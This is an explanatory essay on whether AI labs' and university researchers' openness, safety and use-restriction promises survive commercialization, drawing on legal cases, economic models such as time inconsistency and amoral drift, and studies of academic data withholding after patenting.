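# Do Commitments Made During AI Research Survive Commercialization?

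## What is a research-phase commitment, and what would it mean for one to survive?

AI research groups often make public promises about their future conduct, such as publishing their findings, withholding systems they think are unsafe, or keeping their work out of weapons. Many later sell their work or the whole organization, and then have to keep these promises while answering to customers and investors. How well they keep a promise depends a good deal on where they wrote it down.

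At its launch as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world." In August 2025, by then a business with paying customers, it made a similar promise by releasing the two language models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) under a standard open-source licence. That licence, SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), gives anyone who takes the models free, "perpetual" and "irrevocable" permission to copy and modify them and to use the OpenAI patents they depend on.

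The licence covers much less than the blog post did. It applies to one release, not everything OpenAI might patent, and a user who sues, claiming that the models infringe a patent, loses the patent permission. But OpenAI cannot revoke the licence, whereas it could rewrite the blog promise at any time and has since published a weaker one. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), the company pledges to "only use our patents defensively", so long as the other party does not bring claims against it or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

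### The terms

The *research phase* is the period when a group mainly studies and publishes, before it sells or licenses its work for revenue. *Commercialization* is the move to earning money from that work. The boundary is seldom a single date. For example, OpenAI already wrote in its 2015 launch post that it expected to work with companies to deploy new technologies.

A *commitment* is a stated limit on a group's own future conduct, whether or not a court would enforce it. This definition excludes most mission statements. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three amount to benefiting humanity. A mission that broad doesn't rule out any particular act, at least until someone writes it into a document with legal force.

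Commitments come in three kinds:

- An *openness commitment* is a promise to publish findings or to share data, code, materials or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).
- A *safety commitment* is a promise to test, protect, delay or withhold a system because of the harm it could do. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for example, companies promised "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weak points.
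- A *use restriction* bans certain applications, such as weapons or surveillance, or bans commercial use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and all four later reversed course.

These commitments can conflict. A lab that has promised both to publish its weights and to withhold dangerous systems cannot keep both promises once it trains a dangerous system.

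### Five routes to market, and who holds the promise afterwards

Under a patent licence, the university or laboratory keeps the patent and lets a company use it. The laboratory is still bound by its earlier promises, but the company takes on only the obligations in the licence. A professor's public promise to share materials therefore does not bind the company unless the licence includes it.

A **spinout** is a company formed to commercialize work done in a university or a larger laboratory. Even if the people are the same, the company is a new legal person, bound at first only by the promises it signs. Patents are a partial exception. In *Cardiovascular Systems, Inc. v. Cardio Flow, Inc.* (2020), a federal court in Minnesota refused to enforce a settlement agreement against a medical-device company that had not signed it, but held that the patent licence in the agreement "runs with the patents".

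A dispute over Ethernet, the common standard for wired networks, shows how a promise can get lost along this route. In 1994 the chipmaker National Semiconductor told the standards body IEEE that if it built National's technology into the standard, any manufacturer could license it for a single payment of $1,000. The patents then went to Vertical Networks, which IT World Canada describes as a National spin-off. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes what happened next in *Federal Trade Commission Takes Jurisdiction of Intellectual Property Practices*. Vertical took the patents subject to existing licences and other encumbrances, but by late 2001 it wanted more revenue, so it wrote to 64 companies demanding substantially more than the old fee. It turned away those that offered the original fee. In 2003 it passed the patents to a firm called N-Data and went out of business.

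According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint, N-Data knew about the 1994 promise and refused to honour it. Under a 2008 settlement, N-Data could not enforce the patents without first offering a licence based on the old terms. The commissioners split three to two, and the dissenting chairman objected that the majority had found no limiting principle. The promise therefore bound a *successor* (a buyer, licensee, spinout or converted company that takes over the work), but only after a federal agency intervened fourteen years later.

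What happens to commitments in an **acquisition** depends largely on what the buyer buys. If it buys the shares, the company remains the same legal person and is still bound by its contracts, but the buyer now picks the people who can rewrite its policies. If it buys only the code and patents, most promises stay with the seller unless the sale agreement transfers them. Commitments can be lost even if a bid fails. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that boards drop costly social commitments to fend off buyers who would drop them anyway, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) applies their theory to AI labs.

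**Corporate conversion** changes an organization's legal form but keeps the organization itself. OpenAI, for example, went from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" hybrid to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance returns against a stated public benefit. The converted company is usually still bound by its old contracts, but the conversion changes whom the directors must serve and who has standing to object. With an **in-house product**, the same company holds the promise and has the same power to amend it as before, but now also has a commercial reason to do so.

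### Forms of promise and the durability test

A group can make the same promise in a public statement, an internal policy, a licence, a contract, a corporate charter, the charitable purpose of a non-profit, or, if it can persuade a legislature, a statute. The *durability test* distinguishes these forms by four questions: who can change the promise, who can enforce it, what remedy follows a breach, and whether it binds a successor. The table gives the usual answers, mainly for the United States.

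| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Remedy | Binds a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The maker, alone | Sometimes a person who relied on it, or a consumer-protection agency | Mostly bad press; occasionally a court or agency order | Seldom |
| Internal policy | Management or the board | Management or the board | A delayed release, internal discipline | Only if the new owner keeps it |
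| Licence | The licensor, for future releases; for copies already out, only as the terms allow | The licensor, against misuse; the user, as a defence | Loss of permission, damages, injunction | Usually, for the permission itself |
| Contract | The parties together | The parties | Damages, termination, sometimes an injunction | Only if the successor takes it on |
| Corporate charter | Directors and shareholders, by vote | Directors and some shareholders | A court order | Yes, until the new owners amend it |
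| Charitable purpose | The non-profit, usually with official or court approval | Mainly state attorneys general | A blocked deal, recovery of assets | The assets stay tied to it |
| Statute | The legislature | A regulator or prosecutor | Fines, orders | Yes, if the law covers the successor |

Lawyers disagree most about the public statement. In *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), the law firm MBHB called OpenAI's patent pledge an aspiration. It argued that OpenAI can rescind the pledge on its own, that a company OpenAI sued could not use it as a defence, and that a buyer of the patents would probably not be bound by it.

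An English judge gave somewhat more legal effect to a similar pledge. In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna announced on its website that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers, and in 2022 it sued Pfizer and BioNTech. JUVE Patent's *Moderna takes first win in UK trials with Pfizer and BioNTech* reports that the judge found the two companies had "non-contractual consent" to use the technology. He also found that Moderna had validly retracted the pledge by 7 March 2022, according to The Global Legal Post's *Partial win for Moderna in Covid-19 vaccine patent battle*. The pledge therefore protected the companies for about seventeen months, rather than until May 2023 as they had argued.

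Some proposals would make such statements enforceable. In *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), the legal scholar Jorge Contreras proposes letting any participant in a market enforce a public patent pledge unless it had knowingly rejected the pledge, and holding later buyers of the patents to the pledge as well (FRAND stands for "fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory" licensing). The FTC can already treat failure to follow a voluntary public pledge as deception, as *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* points out, and it has pursued firms that falsely claimed to follow transatlantic privacy rules. This helps when a company breaks a pledge it still claims to follow, but it probably does little when the company openly changes its policy first.

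Even a legally binding commitment can be weak. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company writes its own. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic met the California law with a separate, less detailed document and kept its fuller policy voluntary.

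Suppose a university laboratory writes on its website, "We will release the weights of every model we train." The head of the laboratory can delete that sentence at any time. Nobody has a contract to enforce, though a firm that had built a product in reliance on the next release might try to sue. If the laboratory breaks the promise, the likely consequence is embarrassment. If the group leaves to form a spinout, the promise does not bind the new company.

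Now suppose the university licenses a face-recognition model to a company, forbids police use, reserves the right to end the licence on breach, and requires any later owner of the company to sign the same terms. This promise is much stronger because the company cannot change the clause alone, losing the licence would hurt it, and the clause also binds later owners. But the people the clause protects cannot enforce it. Only the university can, and it can also waive the clause, perhaps in return for a higher royalty.

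### Five outcomes

A commitment is *kept* if the group's conduct still fits the original words. It is *narrowed* if it still stands but covers less, as when Moderna limited its pledge in March 2022 to vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. It is *replaced* if the group withdraws it and makes a different promise on the same subject. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair did not mention its 2020 emissions target in its financial statements when that year came, and had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045. A commitment is *dropped* if the group withdraws it without replacing it.

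The remaining label, *never binding*, is for promises whose wording never constrained the maker. OpenAI's 2015 assurance that researchers "will be strongly encouraged to publish" is close to this, since a lab can encourage publication and still publish very little. MBHB reads the later patent pledge the same way, because "activities that harm us" might include ordinary competition. A promise does not get this label just because it is legally unenforceable, since a lab can still keep or break it.

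News reports often fail to distinguish between narrowing a commitment and dropping it. For example, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) relayed the Future of Life Institute's finding that four labs had "weakened or eliminated" commitments to pause development, a phrase that covers both.

A promise can also change without being broken. Some promises expire under their own terms. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments intended them to last only until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so a signatory that stopped on that day would have kept its word. Other promises rest on a mistake. Lawfare reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in May 2025 that in 2015 the founders had no detailed sense of how they would accomplish their mission. That may well be true, but anyone who wanted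 to get out of an expensive promise would say the same. It helps to ask whether the maker announced the change before acting on it, and whether the stated reason would have mattered if no money had been at stake.

Some promises turn out to be mistakes, which is an argument against making every promise irrevocable. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that once it released the weights, attackers could retrain the models for harm and the company could not revoke access. It tried such retraining itself before release and judged the risk acceptable. Under the licence, OpenAI could not have reversed the release if that judgment had been wrong.

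### Which promises get noticed

It is hard to measure how often commitments survive, because broken promises make news and most kept ones do not. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, includes only inconsistent statements, shifting positions and broken promises by AI companies, so it can prove that reversals happen but cannot show how often. Suppose labs make 100 promises, keep 80 and break 20, and reporters cover 15 of the broken ones and 4 of the kept ones. A reader of the coverage would see 15 broken promises in 19 cases and conclude that labs break about four in five, when they actually break one in five.

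The bias can also run the other way, making commitments look more successful than they were. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) started from a full list of 1,041 firms with emissions targets for 2020 and traced what became of each. The firms met 633 targets and missed 88, and another 320 disappeared without any disclosed outcome. The researchers found press coverage of 48 successes, 3 failures and no disappearances, which implied a success rate of 94 per cent when the actual rate was 61 per cent. All three firms in the failure stories had admitted failure in their own reports. Some firms seem to have replaced their disappeared targets with tougher ones, but 63 per cent of the disappeared targets whose outcome the researchers could calculate would have been missed.

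AI companies get more hostile attention than most of those firms did, so their famous reversals are probably over-represented in the record, while promises by obscure laboratories may disappear unnoticed. The remedy, which Jiang and colleagues used, is to list the promises first and then follow all of them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for the 16 companies that signed the commitments, scoring each on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

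But a company could earn a point only through its own public documents, and the companies had mostly never promised to publish any. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some of them may guard their weights well without saying so publicly, and the researchers note that some largely do not develop models at all.

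## Why does a promise that was cheap in research become costly in business?

A research group that promises to publish its work usually gives up little, because it has nothing to sell. Once it has a product, keeping that promise gives its results to competitors. Even if the group was sincere at the start and still holds the same values, breaking the promise can now look like the better choice.

### Time inconsistency

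Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, when the best plan to announce today is not the best one to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyzes the problem in government policy. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for dams there, but people know that once the houses are up, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So people build the houses, and the government pays for the dams.

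The problem comes from the order of events. A government that could commit to a policy in advance would consider both the protection dams give later and the building they encourage now. If it decides later, the houses are already there, so it considers only the protection. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that this happens even when the government and its citizens want the same things and nothing unforeseen occurs.

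A laboratory that promises to publish everything is in a similar position. Because of the promise, researchers join, donors give money and other groups share their results. Some years later, the lab has a valuable model. It will keep the donors' money and the researchers' work even if it withholds the model, so if it reconsiders whether to publish, it sees mainly what it would lose by publishing.

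In Kydland and Prescott's model, people foresee the reversal, so the announcement never fools them. Recruits and donors may be less far-sighted, and if so, a lab can attract money and talent with an unenforceable promise before breaking it. But the lab has to keep recruiting, and people who remember the broken promise may be harder to recruit.

### A simple condition

As an illustration, say that a group keeps a promise when

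C ≤ qP + R

where C is the cost of keeping it, q the chance that someone enforces it, P the penalty if they do, and R the loss of reputation from breaking it. The invented figures below are for a promise to publish a model.

| | Research phase | After revenue arrives |
|---|---|---|
| C, cost of keeping the promise | $0.2 million in staff time | $50 million in lost profit |
| q, chance of enforcement | 5% | 5% |
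| P, penalty | $2 million | $20 million |
| R, loss of reputation | $1 million | $10 million |
| qP + R | $1.1 million | $11 million |
| Outcome | Keeps it | Breaks it |

The penalty and the loss of reputation both grew tenfold, but the cost of keeping the promise grew 250-fold. Better enforcement alone would not make the promise worth keeping, because even if enforcement were certain, the total loss from breaking it would be only $30 million. With an even chance of enforcement, the penalty would have to be at least $80 million to make keeping the promise worthwhile.

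Both q and R also depend on someone noticing the breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the policies in which developers link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and found that some companies had made theirs vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or is backing out of its commitment. The study cautions that a weaker document does not always mean weaker practice. Either way, a company that edits its policy quietly probably loses less reputation than one that announces a retreat.

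The condition leaves out people who keep their word because they think they should, but those people may no longer be in charge by the time the promise becomes expensive to keep.

### Moving a project into a firm

The cost of keeping a promise may jump when a project moves from a university to a firm, rather than rise gradually. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) presents a model in which this move becomes worthwhile at a definite stage. Scientists like to choose their own research and will accept lower pay for that freedom, while firms pay more and tell them what to work on.

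A project in the model has several stages and yields a product, worth V, only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can do the practical work, which succeeds with probability p, or follow another line of research that may appeal more but does nothing for the product. The scientist prefers the practical work with probability α. Otherwise, having to do it is as bad for the scientist as losing z in pay.

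A university pays a basic wage, w, and lets the scientist choose. A firm always orders the practical work, so it has to pay w + (1 − α)z to make up for the risk that the scientist will dislike the task. At the last stage, the expected payoffs are:

- in the firm, pV − w − (1 − α)z;
- in the university, αpV − w.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the firm does better when (1 − α)pV is greater than (1 − α)z, which simplifies to **pV > z**. The same condition holds at earlier stages, with V replaced by the value of reaching the next stage, which is smaller because more can still go wrong and the firm has more wages left to pay.

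For example, in a three-stage project with V = $4 million, p = 0.5, α = 0.8, w = $100,000 and z = $500,000, the firm's wage is $200,000. The calculation runs backwards from the last stage.

| Stage | Value of success at this stage | p × that value | Payoff in university | Payoff in firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,800,000 |
| 2 | $1,800,000 | $900,000 | $620,000 | $700,000 |
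| 1 | $700,000 | $350,000 | $180,000 | $150,000 |

The third column is below $500,000 only at stage 1, so the project should start in the university and move to the firm after its first success.

Openness is one of two things the scientists lose in the move to business. In the model, universities publish whatever they do not sell, but a scientist who sells an idea promises not to publish it or share it with anyone else. Aghion and colleagues assume this secrecy rather than derive it, though it is easy to see why a buyer would want it.

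Scientists also lose the choice of what to research. A firm could pay them less if they believed its promise to leave that choice to them, but it cannot make the promise believable. This is again a problem of time inconsistency, here within a single laboratory. Once it is clear which experiments lead to the product, the owner can buy equipment that is useless for anything else.

Real firms are less strict. According to the paper, 3M and Google apparently let some employees spend a day a week on their own research. In an extension of the model, managers must work to understand a project before they can direct it, and they put in more effort as the payoff gets closer. Researchers should therefore expect their freedom to shrink as a product approaches, even if the official policy stays the same.

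A project can also move to a firm too early. In one of the paper's examples, an eight-stage project has a 7.8 per cent chance of success if it stays in academia for three stages, but only 4.4 per cent if it leaves after one, because the firm hires fewer scientists for the early work. The example favors universities because it sets the academic wage at zero.

### Amoral drift

Someone who buys a whole company can end its promises even when most of its shareholders want to keep them. Hart and Zingales (2017) call the resulting tendency *amoral drift* in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. In their example, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution that falls on other people. The dirty choice is worse for society because it leaves only $90 after subtracting the harm from pollution.

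Shareholders in the model care about such harm, but only when they feel responsible for it. Each gives it a weight λ between 0 and 1, and votes for the clean choice if 100 > 150 − 60λ, which is true when λ is above 5/6. If everyone's λ is 0.9, the dirty choice is worth only $96 to them, so they would all vote for the clean choice and the company would trade at $100.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers to buy shares at a price that values the company at $120, and says that once it has a majority it will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. A small shareholder does better by selling at $120 whether or not the bid succeeds. If it fails, the seller can buy back in at $100, and if it succeeds, the seller avoids being forced out at $110. Since one small holding will almost never decide the outcome, the seller also hardly feels responsible for the pollution. Everyone sells,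 and the bidder makes the company dirty and earns $30. A board that expects such a bid may make the company dirty before the bid arrives.

A buyer with a conscience who bought the dirty company to clean it up would lose money, because they would have to pay at least $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once it was clean.

It is doubtful how far this applies today. Hart and Zingales call the unrestricted takeover market "a thing of the past in the United States". Takeover defences now generally force a vote, in which these shareholders would choose the clean option. They think some drift persists because directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize the share price. The result also depends on how shareholders' consciences work. Shareholders who asked what would happen if everyone sold would reject the bid, because the extra $20 is less than the $54 at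 which they value the harm.

### Capital, rivals and staff with shares

The leading AI start-ups grew up as private companies, so a bidder could not take control by buying shares from many small investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* therefore traces the pressure to "superstakeholders", the essential employees and suppliers who also own a stake in the company. A young lab needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power long before it has the cash to pay for them, so it pays partly in shares.

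When OpenAI's non-profit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Altman was back within days. A few months later, employees sold shares at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The article's account of what happened is explicitly speculative. Loyalty to Altman, or anger at a board that explained itself badly, could also have produced the revolt.

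*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the holdings of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion after its stock-market debut in November 2026. That averages about $44 million each, though the holdings are surely very unequal. If a safety delay lowered the share price by 1 per cent, the average employee would lose about $440,000 on paper. But shares can also make employees more independent, since those who have already cashed out can afford to resign on principle. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

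Computing bills, like share prices, make it more expensive for a lab to keep a promise to pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing for its share sale, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. A lab with bills six times its cash depends on continued revenue, which it did not have to protect when it had no customers.

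Rivals also raise C. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competitors can undercut a lab that spends on safety, so when one lab lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

Hart and Zingales are less sure that competition drives out good behaviour. Suppose a factory makes 10 units, at a cost of $6 each if dirty and $8 if clean. At a price of $10, going clean means giving up $20 of profit. If rivals push the price down to $7, the dirty factory earns only $10 of profit, and its owners can avoid the harm by closing and giving up that $10. Owners with a conscience should find that easier. But few managers want to close, and closing may not prevent much harm if a dirty rival would take over the customers. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do something bad because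 others would do it anyway.

### When keeping a promise pays

Customers sometimes have their own reasons to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which businesses build on a provider's AI and bear the cost when it misbehaves. These businesses are willing to pay the provider for extra safety training, even though the provider is assumed to have no liability for accidents and suffer no direct damage to its reputation. A bank might pay for a chatbot that does not give its customers false advice, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same AI system to design a weapon.

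A promise can also lower a lab's salary bill if recruits accept less pay in return for it. Aghion and colleagues cite the economist Scott Stern, who in 2004 compared job offers made to biology PhDs who had more than one. Jobs that promised some research freedom or encouraged publication paid roughly 20 to 30 per cent less. If the lab in the earlier illustration employed 200 researchers at $300,000 each, a 20 per cent saving would be worth $12 million a year. That would raise the reward for keeping the promise from $11 million to $23 million, still well short of the $50 million cost. With 1,000 researchers, the saving would be $60 million, and the lab should keep its promise. However, AI researchers with large shareholdings might not accept the same discount as young biologists.

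Investors are less likely to hold a company to its promises. Some economists argue that ethical investors pay less for the shares of harmful companies, so that good behaviour raises the share price. Hart and Zingales thought this too optimistic, since plenty of decent people own tobacco shares. Yet *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, sometimes in favour of steps that may lower a company's market value. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its chief executive's reputation among the business risks it disclosed to investors. Such lists tend to include almost anything that could go wrong, so this is weak evidence of how much the company would pay to protect that reputation.

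These models often predict the same reversal for different reasons. The timing of the reversal and the kind of promise can help distinguish the models.

| Model | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Labs revise promises after recruits and donors have acted on them, even with the same owners and no new facts | Labs keep expensive promises that nobody can enforce |
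| Scientists' control over research | Openness ends when a lab sells an idea or nears a product; early-stage work stays freer | Firms publish work close to a product as readily as basic research |
| Amoral drift | Companies with many small owners drop costly commitments; those controlled by a committed founder keep them longer | Founder-controlled labs retreat just as fast |
| Staff and suppliers with shares | Reversals follow pressure from people the lab cannot replace, whatever its charter says | Employees with large holdings press for costly safety measures |
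| Customers who pay for safety | Promises that protect paying customers last; those that protect strangers or help rivals do not | Business customers choose cheaper models despite frequent failures |

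## Did scientists share less once universities began to patent?

By the late 1990s, American life scientists regularly refused one another's requests for data and materials, and those with business interests refused somewhat more often. It is harder to show that patenting caused these refusals, because the main surveys began long after universities had started to patent and have no earlier figures for comparison. Studies that followed particular discoveries as their legal status changed suggest that patents alone did modest harm, and that it mattered more who controlled the things other scientists could not easily make, such as a strain of mice or a private database.

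### How a finding becomes a licence

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets American universities own and license inventions they make with federal research money. Before that, the government usually owned them. In The Harvard Crimson's *Patent Pending* (2016), David Winwood, who led the trade association for university licensing staff, says that such inventions used to "just go away and die". The association's members owe much of their work to the law, but Winwood's concern is reasonable, since a company may not spend years developing a drug that a rival can copy.

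A university's technology transfer office handles patenting and licensing. A researcher reports a useful discovery to the office, which decides whether the discovery could be patented and whether any company is likely to pay for a licence. If so, the office files an application and looks for a licensee. It can license the patent to many companies or exclusively to one. The university must share the royalties with the inventor, and the government keeps a free licence for its own use.

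Patenting can slow publication even when everyone means to publish. Many countries refuse a patent on anything the inventor has already made public, so the university's patent office may ask a researcher to hold back a paper until it has filed an application. American law is more lenient and gives inventors a year to file after making an invention public. Corporate sponsors also restrict early publication, according to American Scientist's *Sharing in Science*, and university policies often support these restrictions to protect the university's own patent rights.

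*Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) reports that American universities received 434 patents in 1983 and 3,259 in 2003. The Bayh-Dole Act was only one cause of the increase. *Why Did Universities Start Patenting?* (Berman) describes earlier agreements that required universities to put someone in charge of inventions, and these administrators had formed a professional association by 1974. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1980 that genetically engineered organisms could be patented, which gave biologists much more to patent.

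### Surveys of withholding

Blumenthal and colleagues (1997) surveyed 2,167 life-science faculty. In the previous three years, about 20 per cent had delayed publishing some result by more than six months, and about 9 per cent had refused to share results with another university scientist. Some delayed to apply for a patent, others to protect a scientific lead or to slow the spread of results they did not like. Withholding was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial faculty. Productive scientists have more results that other people want, so business interests may explain only part of the difference.

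Eric Campbell and colleagues surveyed 1,240 geneticists about data sharing. Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002) reports that 47 per cent of those who had asked a colleague for data or materials behind a published finding had been refused at least once in three years. Colleagues refused about 10 per cent of requests, but a scientist who makes six requests, each with a 10 per cent chance of refusal, has a 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 per cent chance of being refused at least once. Twenty-eight per cent of the geneticists said that refusals had left them unable to confirm published research.

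Scientists also withhold information that nobody has asked for. In a later study led by Blumenthal, 44 per cent of geneticists and 32 per cent of other life scientists said they had withheld data, according to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*. Those who had withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding.

Walsh and colleagues tried to separate patents from other obstacles, which none of these figures does. In 2004 they surveyed academic biomedical researchers and received replies from 414 in a random sample and another 93 who worked on three heavily patented proteins. In the random sample, 381 people answered whether they had used knowledge covered by someone else's patent in the previous two years, and only 32 thought they had. Four of the 32 had to change their approach because they had trouble getting permission, five delayed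 an experiment by more than a month, and none gave up. Changes and delays therefore each affected about 1% of the 381. Results were similar for the three proteins, where trouble had been expected.

Materials were a bigger problem. In the previous two years, about 75 per cent of respondents had asked another laboratory for something such as a cell line, a protein or unpublished data. Other academics failed to meet 18 per cent of the requests they received, and companies failed to meet 33 per cent of theirs. Unmet requests to academics led to about one abandoned project a year for every ten researchers. Among genomics researchers, for whom a comparison with Campbell's survey is possible, the refusal rate had risen from about 10 to 18 per cent in roughly five years.

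The same respondents said they had turned down only 6 per cent of requests from other academics. Perhaps some did not count an unanswered email as a refusal. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

Suppliers who agree to share a material may still attach conditions. About 42 per cent of requests led to a *material transfer agreement*, a contract that sets out what the recipient may do with the material. Thirty per cent of these agreements restricted publication, and 38 per cent included *reach-through rights*, which give the supplier a claim on inventions made with the material. Companies asked for both much more often than universities did. Eight per cent of the researchers had to stop work for more than a month while they negotiated terms.

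After allowing for factors such as competition and the type of owner, Walsh and colleagues found that requests for patented materials were not significantly more or less likely to succeed than other requests. Drugs were by far the hardest material to get. Suppliers refused about 8 per cent more often for each additional laboratory competing with theirs. Scientists with a history of business activity refused only about 1 per cent more often.

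Patents stopped so few projects partly because hardly anyone looked for them. Only 5 per cent of the academics surveyed regularly checked, even after *Madey v. Duke*, a 2002 court decision that left university researchers with little protection against patent suits. The survey's reassuring result could have gone out of date quickly if a patent owner had begun suing academics.

### Following discoveries instead of scientists

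A survey may miss people who avoided a topic without finding out why it was difficult, but citations can sometimes reveal them. Murray and Stern (2007), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder The Free Flow Of Scientific Knowledge*, studied 169 discoveries that scientists had both published and patented. The patent office usually grants a patent years after the paper appears, so other scientists can use the finding before the patent exists. Murray and Stern compared citations to these papers before and after the grant with citations to similar papers from the same journal that had no patent.

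Suppose a patented paper and its comparison papers each receive 10 citations a year before the patent is granted. Afterwards, the comparison papers fall to 8, because papers are cited less as they age, and the patented paper falls to 7. The estimated effect of the patent is the drop from 8 to 7, or 12.5 per cent. Murray and Stern estimated a decline of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, which grew in the years after the grant.

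Patenting does not seem to make scientists publish less. *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction of (Public) Research Output* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009) followed 3,862 academic life scientists over their careers. Successful scientists are more likely to patent, so the study reweighted its sample to make patenters and non-patenters resemble each other. Scientists who patented went on to publish more, and the quality of their papers was no worse. Their topics may have shifted towards questions of commercial interest.

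Two studies of human genes reached apparently opposite conclusions about ownership. Heidi Williams's *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) examined genes that the company Celera sequenced before the publicly funded Human Genome Project did. Celera charged for its data and used contracts to restrict redistribution and commercial use. Its control over a gene ended when the public project sequenced the same gene, which took two years at most. Later research and product development on Celera's genes was 20 to 30 per cent lower than on genes that had always been public. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

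Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found that patents on human genes had no substantial effect on follow-on innovation. They showed that patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also made use of differences in leniency among patent examiners, which make the outcome of an application partly a matter of luck.

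The contrast may be explained by how Celera's contracts differed from an ordinary gene patent. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, so scientists could read a patented sequence and, in practice, often ignore the patent. Celera's customers had to agree to its terms before they could use the data.

### DuPont's mice

In the early 1980s Philip Leder's laboratory at Harvard put a cancer gene into mouse embryos and produced the OncoMouse, which readily develops tumours. The chemical company DuPont had given Harvard $6 million for Leder's research, which entitled it to an exclusive licence to the resulting inventions, according to *Managing Innovation* (Blaug, Chien and Shuster, 2004). The patents, first granted in 1988, covered almost any non-human mammal engineered to carry a cancer-causing gene, so a scientist who built a quite different cancer mouse from scratch would probably still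 infringe them.

DuPont at first charged researchers little and set few conditions, but by the mid-1990s it required regular reports on experiments, limited the exchange of mice between colleagues, and claimed reach-through rights over any commercial product from the work. *When Ideas Are Not Free* (Murray and Stern, 2007) adds that DuPont asked to see papers before publication. The company was similarly strict about Cre-lox, a technique its own scientists had developed for switching off a gene in a chosen tissue. Companies rarely enforced their rights against academics in this way, according to BioCentury's *New model for academic licensing*.

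Many scientists ignored the rules. Some swapped mice against their universities' advice, and in 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, announced that it would supply OncoMice without a licence. Cre-lox mice were harder to get. No open repository stocked them until 1998, and scientists who had made one often wanted co-authorship in exchange for sharing it. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months and might infringe the patent anyway.

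The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the affected research, negotiated agreements with DuPont on Cre-lox (*Memorandum of understanding*, 1998) and the OncoMouse (*Memorandum of Understanding*, 1999). Both let NIH scientists use the patents free of charge for non-commercial research, and DuPont agreed to offer the same terms to non-profit institutions with NIH funding. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a one-page form replaced costly licences and annual reports. In Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements*, a DuPont vice president called the Cre-lox deal "a role model" for other companies.

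The agreements still left DuPont a good deal of control. A university that received mice from NIH could not pass them on to a third party, and nobody could use them for "the direct benefit of any for-profit institution" without a separate deal. The free permission lasted only until the patents expired, after which researchers would no longer need it.

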